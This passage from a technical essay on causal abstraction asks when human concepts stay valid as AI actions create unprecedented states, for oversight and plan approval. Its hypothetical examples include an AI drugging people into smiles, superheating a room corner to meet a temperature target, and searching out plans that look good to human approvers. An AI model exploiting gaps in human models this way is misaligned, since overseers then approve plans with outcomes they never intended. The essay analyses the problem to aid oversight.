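The agreed meaning of "cooperation" matters too. If its meaning were also open, H could mean misery and C could mean a refusal to cooperate. Misery causes refusal in every context, so this reading would pass uniformly and the transferred values would be reversed. Xia and Bareinboim point out that exact transformations permit rearrangements of equally probable values even if the result has no causal interpretation, and that a context map ties the two models together more meaningfully. A context map can rule out rearrangements that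 break the human equations, but not those that leave the equations intact.

Now suppose the person allows that a grudge or a bribe (F2) can reverse the effect of happiness on cooperation. The smiling reading passes again if people only observe, because the context map can attribute every miserable smile to a grudge. To rule it out, people must be able to intervene on smiles. In the AI's model, making someone smile never changes whether they cooperate, but in the human model changing H always changes C, with or without a grudge.

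But if the person also allows that some people cooperate, or refuse, regardless of how happy they are, even this test fails, because the context map can send every person to one of those two kinds. Adding detail about how individuals respond repaired the treatment model, but here similar detail lets in the wrong reading. A human model that allows for every possible response will pass the uniform test more easily, but it is less help in identifying what its words refer to.

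### What uniformity leaves open

Beckers and Halpern introduced uniform transformations partly to exclude unrelated pairs of models, such as the room and the election. With the maps they give, the election is nonetheless a uniform transformation of the room, so they are mistaken when they write that neither model in such a pair is a uniform transformation of the other. Their τ sends every state of the room to the same election result, so every distribution over the room's contexts has the same pushforward. One election context produces that result, and the context map can send every context of the room to that context. By their own theorem, this is enough for a uniform transformation.

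Another of their examples has a similar flaw. It starts with any model and adds a variable X* that influences every other variable. When X* = 1, everything behaves as before, but when X* = 0, the equations can be anything. The map τ copies each state of the original model and adds X* = 1. The enlarged model is then a uniform transformation of the original, however it behaves when X* = 0. (The last line of the printed example mistakenly has X* = 1 here.) The supposedly coarser model therefore contains a range of possibilities with no counterpart in the finer one.

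Requiring τ to be surjective excludes both cases, because every high-level state must then correspond to some low-level state. This is a little too strict for value transfer. A person may believe in a spirit that could suspend the laws of nature but never does. Nothing in the AI's model corresponds to such a suspension, but the person's values about health could still transfer once someone deleted that possibility from the person's model.

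The freedom to choose ω creates another problem. Suppose that in one model a switch controls a lamp, and in another the switch and the lamp have separate causes. In the first, the allowed interventions set the switch. In the second, they set both the switch and the lamp, always to the same value. If τ is the identity map and ω translates "set the switch to on" as "set both to on", each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Now suppose the AI uses the second model and a person uses the first. The AI plans to turn on both the switch and the lamp directly, but the person hears only that it will turn on the switch. They predict the same result, but the person has approved only the action on the switch.

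Beckers and Halpern fix this by deriving ω from τ. An intervention sets some low-level variables to certain values. If τ maps the set of all low-level states with those values to exactly the set of high-level states in which certain high-level variables have certain values, then the intervention translates to setting those high-level variables to those values. Otherwise, it has no translation. In the room, the states with both bulbs out map to exactly the states with the lamps off, so removing both bulbs translates to turning the lamps off. In the switch example, setting the low-level switch now has to translate to setting the high-level switch, so the models no longer match.

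These repairs together define a τ-abstraction. It requires

- a surjective τ,
- a surjective context map τ_U, and
- allowed high-level interventions that are exactly the derived translations of the allowed low-level ones.

Every τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation, and its definition mentions no probabilities.

Deriving ω from τ can also rule out some of the abstractions that uniformity rules out. In the simplest model of happiness, suppose that people can raise wellbeing. If H means smiling, the states with high wellbeing include every combination of smiling and cooperation, so the derived translation of "raise wellbeing" is "do nothing". But raising wellbeing has always made more people smile and cooperate, so the smiling reading fails on past evidence, even if that evidence includes no drugged smiles. If H means wellbeing, the derived translation is "make people happy", and the models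 agree.

How informative a τ-abstraction is still depends on which interventions are allowed. If only observation is allowed, a human model in which wet streets cause rain can be a τ-abstraction of one in which rain wets the streets. A strong τ-abstraction excludes this by requiring every high-level intervention to be the translation of some low-level one, and by allowing every low-level intervention that has a translation. Setting the streets to wet would then have to cause rain in both models.

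Requiring an abstraction to hold for every distribution can be too strict. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with a velocity, a height and a mass, and a coarse model that records only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone leaves every pair of energies possible, since velocity and height could still take any value, so it translates to "do nothing" in the coarse model. But changing the mass changes both energies, so the strong version of τ-abstraction fails. The two models still form a τ-abstraction if setting the mass alone is not allowed.

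### Is the uniform requirement necessary?

In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth skips the uniform definition because he thinks it handles a few odd cases without adding a major idea. He goes straight to τ-abstraction, where he considers the link between τ and ω the main point and the other requirements relatively minor technical conditions.

He has a point about the odd cases. The room and the election are a contrived pair, and uniformity doesn't exclude them anyway. The coin-flip model also passes only when two types of patient are exactly balanced. But approximate balance is less unusual, and a modest trial could easily miss the small prediction errors it leaves. The happiness example needs no balance, because both readings fit every distribution in which nothing else controls people's faces. A long history can consist entirely of such distributions.

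The context map is also one of the conditions that Wentworth calls minor. Without it, the coin-flip model would satisfy his version of τ-abstraction, because τ and the derived ω are both the identity and the probabilities match. Leaving out the uniform step is harmless for anyone who keeps the context map, but it makes it easy to overlook that the context map is what catches this error. Wentworth later found that his favourite example, a fluid as an abstraction of its particles, is not a τ-abstraction, and concluded that the definition applies less widely than he had thought.

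*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* raises a deeper objection, that the problem Beckers and Halpern found is an artefact of structural causal models, in which one distribution over contexts determines both what people observe and what their interventions do. A causal space instead consists of a probability distribution over what people observe and, separately, a distribution over what follows each possible intervention. It has no exogenous variables or equations. A map between causal spaces must preserve the results of interventions regardless of what people ordinarily observe, so the paper argues that nobody can hide a causal difference by choosing convenient probabilities.

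The treatment example tests this reply. To turn the AI's model into a causal space, a modeller has to average over the two types of patient. With equal numbers of each, the coin-flip model gives exactly the same causal space, so the identity map between them satisfies even the paper's strictest definition. This match depends on the equal mix, which was averaged in before the comparison started. If the mix shifts, the AI's causal space changes, and nothing in the old one would have shown that this could happen. The paper's own example of an abstraction averages in the same way. Its interventional distributions have a variance of 5 because of the noise assumed in the underlying equations.

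The room and the election also satisfy the paper's basic definition. The map sends every state of the room to one election result, and setting any election variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so the two sides agree. As the paper notes, its condition doesn't constrain interventions in the target model that start from states of probability zero. The paper also proves that if the map is deterministic and surjective, at most one causal space on the target can fit. This result excludes the unrelated pair but doesn't help with the coin.

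So the reply succeeds only if the averaged results of interventions are all there is to know, or all that will ever matter. As with the doctor who relies on averages, this is true only while the population stays the same and nobody learns more about individual patients.

### How current work defines abstraction

Recent definitions tend to include the context map without using the word "uniform". Lorenz and Tull keep the name "exact transformation" but require more than Rubenstein and colleagues did. Lorenz and Tull's version has one map for a model's outputs and another for its inputs, and the models must agree for every input. If the exogenous variables are inputs, the input map is a context map. Lorenz and Tull also require both maps to be surjective, which they regard as essential to any kind of abstraction.

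They conclude that finely tuned probabilities can't produce unwarranted abstractions in their framework. This depends on how a modeller classifies the hidden causes. If a patient's type is an input, the coin-flip model fails. But their framework also permits variables that have no causes and take each value with a fixed probability. If type is such a variable, with probability one half for each value, and only the original three interventions have a translation, the coin-flip model passes again.

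*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) lets the high-level model be something other than a structural causal model. To find out what would have happened to a patient, we compute the answer in the low-level model and map it to the high level through τ, so no high-level context has to match the patient. This approach still depends on a distribution, because it requires the probability of each detailed state that could underlie a coarse one and of each detailed way to carry out a coarse action.

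Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, adopt the full context-by-context condition. Their definition includes a map between exogenous variables and requires agreement for every exogenous setting and every detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. They compared more than thirty measures of whether a coarse explanation is valid, using ten simulated systems with known explanations and deliberately broken versions of those explanations. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished the known explanations from the broken ones, and only if they also tested the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out.

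Their own measure distinguished valid from broken explanations in every system, and its estimate could settle after as few as 30 sampled interventions. But the definition covers every context, while the measure samples contexts only from the low-level model's given distribution. It therefore misses any mismatch in a context that has zero probability under that distribution, such as a drugged smile in the happiness example.

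## In what ways can an AI's actions produce unprecedented states, and what does each require?

An AI that drugs miserable people into smiling creates a context that had probability zero in the past. It could also bring about new situations in other ways, and an abstraction that holds for every distribution over contexts doesn't cover them all. An AI's actions can produce:

- familiar contexts in new proportions, as when a clinic's patients go from half type A to 90% type A
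- contexts that have never occurred, such as the drugged smile
- a familiar action carried out in an unfamiliar way, such as warming a room by superheating one corner of it
- interventions outside the allowed set, such as forcing a single bulb to burn
- states that no human description fits, such as a patient cooled until both the illness and all bodily processes stop.

### What "every distribution" covers

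A uniform abstraction still holds when an AI changes the proportions in which contexts occur or produces a context that used to have probability zero. By the context-map theorem, every low-level context has a high-level counterpart, and the two models agree in each context separately, whatever its probability. This guarantee covers only contexts that the AI's model contains. If both models omit a drug's effects, no relation between them can account for those effects.

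The other three cases depend on different parts of the definition. An unfamiliar way of acting is covered only if the low-level intervention that carries it out is in the allowed set. Even an exact transformation, which holds for one distribution, requires the models to agree about every intervention in that set. Requiring agreement for more distributions doesn't cover interventions outside it.

Both definitions also assume that τ gives a high-level description of every low-level state. In the treatment example, the human model describes a patient as recovered or not recovered, so τ has to return one of these for the cooled patient. Either answer might satisfy the equations, but neither describes the patient well. Requiring τ to be surjective doesn't help, because that only ensures that every human description applies to some state in the AI's model, not that every such state has a suitable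 one.

### Is the AI's act an intervention or a change in the background?

Beckers and Halpern describe exogenous variables as factors outside the model's control, and suggest that the allowed interventions might be those on variables under our control. But a variable can be exogenous in a model and still be under someone's control, so not everything an AI does is an intervention. In the treatment example, a patient's type is exogenous, yet an AI that runs enrolment could determine the mix of types by choosing where to advertise and whom to admit.

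We can represent this by leaving the patient's type exogenous and saying that the AI changed its distribution. Or we can add the enrolment policy to the AI's model as an endogenous variable that influences type, and say that the AI intervened on the policy. Both describe the same events, but they require different things of the human model.

The repaired human model has an exogenous variable that records whether treatment helps or harms the patient. If enrolment is part of the background, this model is a uniform transformation of the AI's model, because the person can match any mix of patients by changing the probability of "helped". If enrolment is an intervention, the model is no longer a uniform transformation. "Admit mostly type A and treat them" and "admit everyone and treat them" both translate to "treat", since the human model has no enrolment variable, but 90% of patients recover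 under the first plan and 50% under the second. The definition allows only one high-level distribution for both plans, and no single distribution can fit both figures.

This matters when a person compares plans. If the population has already changed and every plan faces the same new mix, the person can update their probabilities once for all the plans. If the plans produce different mixes, the person needs separate probabilities for each plan. Either the AI must report the distribution over contexts that each plan would produce, or the human model needs a variable for enrolment.

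An AI's act counts as a background shift when the human model treats as noise something that the AI can steer. To a person using the coin-flip model, selective enrolment would look like a change in the coin. The AI's model must also be able to produce the same result through its contexts alone, which isn't always possible. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) describes an epidemic on a grid of people, each susceptible, infected or recovered. One exogenous draw fixes the rates at which people move between these states, and without intervention the rates stay constant throughout the run. A temporary lockdown sets the infection rate to zero for part of the run. No distribution over the initial draw can produce that temporary change, so a lockdown has to be an intervention. The model therefore has a separate endogenous variable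 for the rates at each time step, which a policymaker can set.

Dyer and colleagues found that simplified simulators trained only on undisturbed runs can misjudge the effects of interventions and lead policymakers to choose worse policies.

Some actions fall between fixing a variable and changing the background. Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, study actions that replace a variable's equation with another function, which need not be a constant. In their example, a detailed model multiplies two integers and a coarse model records only whether each number is even. Doubling the second integer makes it even in every context without fixing its value, so in the coarse model this action amounts to setting a variable to "even". A list of allowed interventions would omit doubling if it included only those that fix variables to constants.

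Under Massidda and colleagues' definition, a soft intervention can't create new causal dependencies. If an AI persuades type A patients to seek treatment and type B patients to avoid it, and a patient's type did not previously influence treatment, this is not a soft intervention. But the same pattern can arise from a correlation between a patient's type and the treatment the patient would ordinarily receive, and uniformity covers that correlation. Whether a guarantee covers an act can therefore depend on how the modeller represents the act.

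### A familiar action carried out in an unfamiliar way

People usually choose actions at a coarse level and don't specify the details. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of setting a room's temperature to 70°F. Nobody who does this expects the room to average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest freezing. A heater with a fan will probably spread the heat fairly evenly.

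For example, a fan heater might bring all ten equal parts of the room to about 70°F. The average is also 70°F if nine parts are at 30°F and one is at 430°F, but then almost everyone in the room is cold. A coarse model that predicts comfort from average temperature is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

Beckers and colleagues represent this knowledge about methods with an intervention distribution. For each high-level action j, it gives the probability Pr_I(i | j) that someone carries it out by means of the low-level intervention i. Only interventions that ω translates to j can have positive probability. The abstraction error for j is then

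the sum, over all contexts u and interventions i, of Pr_L(u) × Pr_I(i | j) × d(u, i),

where d(u, i) is the distance between the high-level states that the two routes produce. Beckers and colleagues take the largest such error over the high-level actions, using the context map that makes it smallest.

Suppose a wrong prediction about comfort counts as a distance of 1 and a right one as 0. If people use the fan 999 times in 1,000 and heat only the corner the other time, the error for "set the room to 70°F" is 0.001. If an AI takes over and always heats only the corner, the error is 1. A new agent can therefore invalidate the abstraction by changing the intervention distribution, even if the distribution over contexts (the weather, the insulation and every other exogenous variable) stays fixed.

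Beckers and colleagues also define an error that takes the worst low-level intervention instead of an average. In this example that error is 1 from the start. They introduce the averaged version because leaving out rare boundary cases is often what makes an abstraction useful. Averaging is reasonable if whoever heats the room has no particular interest in those cases. But an AI may search through many methods for the one that uses the least energy, or that uses the waste heat from its own computers, and heating the corner could then be its usual method.

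### Why the coarse effect depends on the method

The problem in the room example also affects many ordinary causal claims. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) examines treatments that combine several components, such as education, which includes many kinds of learning. It argues that any causal claim about such a treatment assumes a distribution over the ways of carrying it out, even if nobody states one.

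In one of their simulations, the treatment is the sum of two components. One extra unit of the first component raises the outcome by 1, and one extra unit of the second raises it by 2. Suppose someone raises the total by one unit, of which a share d comes from the first component and 1 − d from the second. The effect is

d × 1 + (1 − d) × 2 = 2 − d.

If the total rises by one unit, split equally between the two components, the effect is 1.5. In the simulation, a standard method also estimates 1.5 from past data, because the outside influence it relies on had raised both components equally. An agent that raises the total by adding only the first component gets an effect of 1. If it adds two units of the first and removes one of the second, the total still rises by one unit, but the effect is zero.

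The method makes no difference if each component's effect is proportional to its weight in the total. For education and wages, an extra year of kindergarten would have to raise future wages as much as an extra year of high school. Tsao and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption.

Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, identify another case in which coarse predictions remain valid. They call an intervention natural if it produces the detailed states in the same proportions already observed with that coarse value. Suppose a company's managers ask for higher total sales. If the staff reach the new total with the mix of products that usually goes with it, the managers can still rely on the past relation between total sales and their effects. An AI told to raise sales may have no reason to keep the usual mix.

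If the usual mix of low-level interventions doesn't hold, someone has to specify another. Zhu and colleagues point out that practitioners would struggle to agree on weights for the many possible interventions. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) calculates the weights by Bayes' rule, but the modeller must first choose a prior over low-level interventions. A prior based on how people act may poorly predict an AI's actions.

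The method used to change a coarse variable can even determine which variable is the cause, so the answer depends on which actions are available to the person asking. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, describe two pairs of variables, one in which X1 causes Y1 and one in which Y2 causes X2. The coarse variables X and Y are the averages of the two Xs and the two Ys. Someone who raises X through X1 will see Y rise too, and may conclude that X causes Y. Someone who raises Y through Y2 will see X rise, and may conclude that Y causes X. If an AI raises X through X2, Y doesn't change.

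Another everyday example is reducing traffic on a road. A strict speed limit may push drivers onto other roads, whereas extra public transport would not. A city that had only ever used public transport to reduce traffic could be surprised by an AI that used speed limits, even though both methods achieve "less traffic on this road".

### Interventions outside the allowed set

An AI may also take an action that has no counterpart among the actions in the human model, such as forcing one voter's ballot when that model tracks only group totals. Xia and Bareinboim make the same point about setting just one variable in a cluster that the coarse model treats as a unit.

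Some new interventions, however, preserve the abstraction. Suppose an AI in the room with two bulbs can force the first one to burn by attaching a battery to it. At least one bulb then burns and the room is light in every context. If ω translates the action to "turn the lamps on", the human model predicts this, so the abstraction still holds in all eight contexts after the action is added to the allowed set.

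By contrast, if the added intervention removes only the first bulb and ω translates it to "do nothing", no context map works. Each new intervention needs a translation and a check in every context, because the abstraction's success on earlier interventions doesn't show whether it will hold for a new one.

### Evaluation, reference and approval

The requirements an abstraction must meet in a new state depend on whether we use it to evaluate outcomes, to pick out what a word refers to, or to let people approve plans. Suppose an AI proposes to enrol a group of patients who are 90% type A and to withhold treatment from all of them. Recovery is worth 1, and withholding treatment carries no penalty. In the coin-flip model, half the patients recover, so the plan is worth 0.5 per patient. Withholding treatment in the usual population is worth the same, so the plan looks neutral. In the AI's model,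 only the type B patients recover, so the plan is worth 0.1 per patient.

If these patients were slightly cheaper to recruit, so that the plan gained 0.01, a person who relied on the coin-flip model would prefer the plan, valuing it at 0.51 and the alternative at 0.50. The true values are 0.11 and 0.50. Telling the person about the enrolment policy wouldn't help, because their model has no variable for type.

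An AI that evaluates the plan with U(v) = u(τ(v)) gets the right answer, 0.1 before any saving on recruitment, because it doesn't use the person's mistaken equation for recovery. It needs only its own predictions to be accurate and τ to be correct for the states the plan reaches.

Evaluation can still fail if people define their utility function over too few variables. In the room with the superheated corner, τ may give the correct average temperature of 70°F. A utility function that depends only on the average would then give the room full marks, even though the rest of it is freezing. If the utility function depends on comfort, and τ describes comfort correctly, the same plan scores badly. People may leave comfort out because, with ordinary heaters, a room at 70°F was always comfortable.

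Finding τ is harder, because the available evidence may not distinguish between two possible meanings of a word. Janzing and Garrido Mejia note that "the temperature" outside could refer to the air around the sensor or to the average over the whole region. The two temperatures largely coincide while people only observe, but they diverge if an AI heats the air around the sensor. Someone who wants a warmer region needs τ to use the regional average, but past sensor readings may not distinguish that average from the local temperature, whereas a controlled experiment on the sensor could.

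The table shows what each use needs in each case, assuming that the AI's own predictions are accurate.

| What is new | Evaluating the outcome | Picking out what a word refers to | Approving the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions of familiar contexts | Nothing further, if τ is right about the familiar states | A reading that does not depend on the old proportions | Human equations that fit the new proportions, and a person who knows those proportions |
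| Contexts | τ must be right about the resulting states | Evidence that separates readings which used to coincide | A context map that covers the new contexts, and a person who knows their probabilities |
| Way of carrying out a familiar action | τ must be right about the resulting states | A reading that still holds under the new method | The predicted result under every method the AI might use |
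| Intervention outside the allowed set | τ must be right about the resulting states | A reading that still holds under the new intervention | A translation of the intervention, and agreement about its effects |
| State with no human description | A decision about how to describe and value the state | A decision about whether the word applies | A human model that includes the state |

Approval is the most demanding use in the first four rows. It requires agreement for every distribution and intervention the AI can bring about, because the person relies on their own equations to predict the result. In the last row, all three uses require people to extend their concepts, and they can't work out how from the old human model.

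### How much can the wrong model cost?

Perfect agreement may be more than approval needs. Suppose the human model misjudges the value of each option by at most δ. Let V(i) be the true expected utility of option i, as calculated with an accurate AI model and U, and let W(i) be its expected utility in the human model. Call the best option a, and let b be the option that looks best in the human model. Then

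V(b) ≥ W(b) − δ ≥ W(a) − δ ≥ V(a) − 2δ.

The first step holds because the human model overvalues b by at most δ. The second holds because the human model rates b at least as high as a, and the third because it undervalues a by at most δ. Choosing by the human model therefore loses at most 2δ in value.

In the clinic with 90% type A patients, the loss comes close to this limit. With the earlier treatment cost of 0.1, treating everyone is worth 0.8 and treating no one is worth 0.1. Under the fair-coin model, these values are 0.4 and 0.5. Each is off by 0.4, so the limit is 0.8. The person treats no one and loses 0.7.

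This is closely related to Zennaro and colleagues' result that the best action stays best if the errors are at most half the gap to the runner-up. If the errors are larger, the choice may be wrong, but the 2δ bound still limits how much worse it can be than the best action.

An abstraction error can supply the value of δ. If utilities range from 0 to 1, the human model misjudges an option by at most the total variation distance between the two routes' predictions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of high-level states. The bound grows in proportion to the range of utilities, so a small error in probability can be serious if some outcomes are catastrophic.

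The bound requires a limit on the error for every option, and a small average error doesn't provide one. Dyer and colleagues average the abstraction error over a distribution of interventions, which lets policymakers give more weight to the ones they care about. If 100 interventions have equal weight, an average error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 1 on one of them and 0 on the other 99. If that error makes a bad option look excellent, an AI that searches for plans people will approve may well find that option.

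The derivation also shows that the loss depends only on how much the human model overvalues the chosen option and undervalues the best one, so a person can greatly underestimate a terrible plan without losing anything. A check on a human model should therefore focus on whether it makes bad plans look good or undervalues the best ones.

### Agreement over what the AI can reach

These results suggest a criterion for how widely an abstraction must hold, based on what the AI's available plans could bring about. Each plan could bring about one or more pairs, each consisting of a distribution over contexts and a low-level intervention, and the reachable set contains all such pairs. For approval, the two routes must agree closely enough on every pair in this set, using the probabilities the person would actually have when judging the plan. For evaluation, τ must be right about every state those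 pairs can produce, except states so unlikely that mistakes about them could not matter.

The set of distributions an AI can reach may be much smaller than the set of all distributions. Suppose the AI can only treat everyone in a district or treat no one, and the share of type A patients there always lies between 45% and 55%. The fair-coin model then misjudges each option by at most 0.05, so the loss is at most 0.1. The actual loss is zero, because treating everyone becomes the better choice only when the share exceeds 55%, which it never does.

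Some actions are impossible for any agent. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a person's day as hours of work, exercise, sleep and other activities, which must add up to 24. No plan can set all four to seven hours, because they would add up to 28. It doesn't matter what a human model predicts for such a day.

In other respects, the reachable set may include more than uniformity covers. Uniformity requires an abstraction to hold for all distributions over contexts, but the reachable set also includes new methods and new interventions. For example, an abstraction could hold for every distribution over the weather and still fail when an AI heats one corner of the room.

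The reachable set also depends on the AI's abilities. If the AI in the district gains control of enrolment, it can produce a group that is 90% type A. If it can test individual patients, it can select a group that is entirely type A. Felekis and colleagues require agreement over a bounded set of distributions, which is closer to this criterion than requiring agreement for one distribution or for all. But the bound has to reflect what the AI can do. People who set it by imagining what they would do themselves may leave out the plans that most need checking.

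People can meet the criterion by improving the human model until it agrees with the AI's model over the whole reachable set, or by limiting the AI's actions until the reachable set fits the model they already have. Requiring the AI to use the fan heater would exclude the superheated corner, but requiring it to keep the room at 70°F would not, because the AI could meet that requirement by superheating the corner.

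## What is lost by insisting that human concepts hold for every distribution?

Requiring an abstraction to hold for every distribution over contexts is cautious when nobody can list everything an AI might bring about, but it excludes many useful human concepts. These concepts average over details that people don't track, and they work only while those details keep roughly their usual proportions.

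Total cholesterol, from the example by Rubenstein and colleagues, is a concept of this kind: it adds harmful LDL cholesterol to protective HDL cholesterol. Suppose, with invented figures, that one extra unit of LDL raises a patient's risk by 2 points and one extra unit of HDL lowers it by 1. If a diet raises the total by one unit, of which a share s is LDL, the patient's risk changes by

2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1.

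The risk rises by 1.4 points when s = 0.8 and falls by 0.4 when s = 0.2, so trials of diets with different mixes would contradict each other, as the historical trials did. Even if HDL had no effect on the heart, the change in risk would be 2s, which still depends on the mix. But in a town where every diet raises cholesterol in about the same mix, a doctor could safely rely on the total.

### Details that make a difference

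Total cholesterol violates what Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. The condition allows two low-level values to share a high-level value only if they have the same effects on everything downstream.

To state this in symbols, they group the low-level variables into clusters, one for each high-level variable, so that τ consists of a separate function τ_C for each cluster C. Write f_C(v, u) for the values that the low-level equations give to the variables in C when the causes of those variables have the values they have in state v, and the context is u. The condition is then

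if τ(v1) = τ(v2), then τ_C(f_C(v1, u)) = τ_C(f_C(v2, u)), for every context u and every cluster C.

A patient with 150 units of LDL and 50 of HDL has the same total cholesterol as a patient with 100 of each. In some contexts only the first will develop heart disease, so the condition fails.

The condition involves no probabilities and must hold in every context, so it is closely related to uniformity. Suppose each high-level variable is a coarser version of one low-level variable. If the condition holds, a modeller can build a uniform abstraction by keeping all the low-level contexts. To compute a high-level variable, the modeller picks any low-level state that fits the high-level values of its causes, applies the low-level equation and then applies τ. The condition ensures that the result is the same whichever state the modeller picks.

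However, the condition tests only τ and the low-level model, not whether a particular human model is right. In the treatment example, τ is the identity map, so no two states share a description and the condition holds trivially. A uniform human model therefore exists, the one that distinguishes types of patient, but the coin-flip model is still wrong.

Xia and Bareinboim observe that people who use abstractions generally assume the condition without being able to check it, since they rarely have the true low-level model. The two researchers expect the condition to fail whenever someone compresses data without regard to causes, because some of the lost information will probably matter later.

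### Moving the missing detail into the background

Xia and Bareinboim's projected abstractions let a modeller keep concepts that break the condition. The modeller splits a low-level variable into a part that the high-level model keeps and a hidden part, which becomes an exogenous variable. Formally, the modeller starts from a τ-abstraction and hides part of some of its variables.

Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under Plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under Plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and Plan 3 is expensive. Company 1 sells the three plans to 40%, 10% and 50% of its customers. Company 2 sells them to 10%, 40% and 50%.

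A data scientist who records only "cheap" or "expensive" wants to know how buying a cheap plan affects the chance of approval. The question is ambiguous, because "buy a cheap plan" could mean Plan 1 or Plan 2. Xia and Bareinboim read it as a random choice between the two, in the proportions in which the customer's company sells them. At Company 1, Plan 1 makes up 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 of the cheap plans, so the chance of approval is

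0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

At Company 2 the proportions are reversed, and the chance is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Both figures match the paper's. The paper also gives an average of 0.596 over all customers, which is correct if Company 1 has 70% of them, as in the appendix. The main text gives Company 1 only half the customers, which would make the average 0.5.

In the high-level model, the new exogenous variable records which cheap plan a customer would get, and the equation for approval uses it. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way gives the right probabilities for every question it can express, including counterfactual ones, as long as its interventions stand for these random choices.

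In the detailed model, a company affects approval only through the plan it sells. The coarse model also needs a direct arrow from the company to approval, because knowing the company helps to predict which cheap plan the customer has. Xia and Bareinboim tested whether such arrows matter, using coloured images of digits and a coarse variable that recorded only whether an image was light or dark. A learner without the arrow never reached the right answer, however much data it had. With the arrow, the learner's error kept falling and stayed below that of a learner that used the full images, so lossy concepts can help in learning about causes.

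### When the mix changes

If a share s of the cheap plans are Plan 1, a claim on a cheap plan succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8s. The figures 0.74 and 0.26 come from the companies' sales habits, which an AI that buys insurance for people need not share.

| Who chooses the cheap plan | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Company 1, in its usual proportions | 0.74 |
| Company 2, in its usual proportions | 0.26 |
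| An AI that always picks Plan 2 | 0.10 |
| An AI that foresees each claim and picks a plan that will refuse it, if there is one | 0.09 |
| An AI that foresees each claim and picks a plan that will approve it, if there is one | 0.91 |

The last two rows assume that the plans' decisions on a claim are independent, so both plans would approve it with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and at least one would with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. Xia and Bareinboim consider using these extremes to define the effect of "buy a cheap plan", but reject them because hardly anyone who asks about cheap plans has them in mind. That is a fair reason for a data scientist who studies existing customers, but for someone about to let an AI do the buying, the extremes are the limits of what "buy a cheap plan" could lead to.

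They also consider giving each customer the cheap plan they would have bought anyway. This leaves open what to do for people who would have bought the expensive plan, and it relies on facts that usually nobody can observe after an intervention.

Suppose an approved claim is worth 1 to a customer of Company 1, and the expensive plan costs 0.3 more than a cheap one. After subtracting the extra cost, the expensive plan is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A cheap plan is worth 0.74, so the customer asks for one. If the AI buys Plan 2, perhaps because it costs slightly less than Plan 1, the customer gets a plan worth 0.1, ignoring the small saving.

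The projected model isn't uniform if buying Plan 1 and buying Plan 2 are both allowed interventions. Both translate to "buy a cheap plan", but they have opposite results for a claim that only Plan 1 would approve, so no single high-level context can match both. A person who learns the AI's buying habits can still put the new s into the model and get the right answer. But comparing two proposals with different mixes would require a separate s for each, just as selective enrolment required separate probabilities for each plan.

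### Gas laws

Thermodynamics averages over far more detail than this. Rubenstein and colleagues put the number of particles in a litre of gas at about 10^22.

When gas in a sealed, insulated box has spread from the left half to fill the whole space, the coarse model predicts that it will stay spread out. But classical mechanics also allows the molecules' motion to run in reverse. If every molecule's velocity were exactly reversed, the molecules would retrace their paths and gather in the left half again. Just after the reversal, the gas would have the same temperature, pressure and density as just before it. The two low-level states therefore share a high-level description but have different futures, which breaks the abstract invariance condition.

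States like the reversed one are extremely rare. If each of N molecules is equally likely to be in either half of the box, the chance that all of them are in the left half is 2^−N. For 100 molecules that is about one in 10^30, and for a litre of gas N is about 10^22.

Physicists can prepare such rare states in some systems. In a spin echo, which many medical scanners use, atomic nuclei in a magnetic field start by pointing the same way and together produce a signal. They turn at slightly different rates, so they drift out of step and the signal fades. A radio pulse then puts the faster nuclei behind the slower ones by as much as they had been ahead. When the faster ones catch up, the signal returns. Someone who had measured only the total magnetisation would have thought the order was permanently lost.

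A modeller could make the coarse gas model uniform by adding a yes-or-no exogenous variable F for whether the molecules are about to regather. Its equation would be "the gas stays spread out unless F = 1". This equation fits every context, but only because it allows either result. To predict that the gas will stay spread out, as the original law did, the modeller must now also judge that F = 1 is extremely improbable. A person who refused to rely on any distribution over F couldn't predict that the air in a room would stay breathable.

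That judgement is safe in practice, because making the gas regather through its own motion would require controlling roughly one yes-or-no fact about each of 10^22 molecules. A pump could also gather the gas, but thermodynamics already describes pumps. In the insurance case, an AI has to control only one such fact per customer, and its job is to choose the plan.

### Natural latents

If many human concepts are averages of this sort, one might hope that an AI will have the same averages somewhere in its model. The theorem about Alice and Bob in *Natural Latents* supports this hope for some concepts. A latent is a variable that an agent adds to its model to explain what it observes. Split the observations into two parts, X1 and X2. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

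- mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)
- redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, for some functions f1 and f2.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

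The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations and that both have latents that satisfy mediation. A natural latent of Alice's must then be a function of Bob's latent. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X1 and X2 are independent by mediation, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

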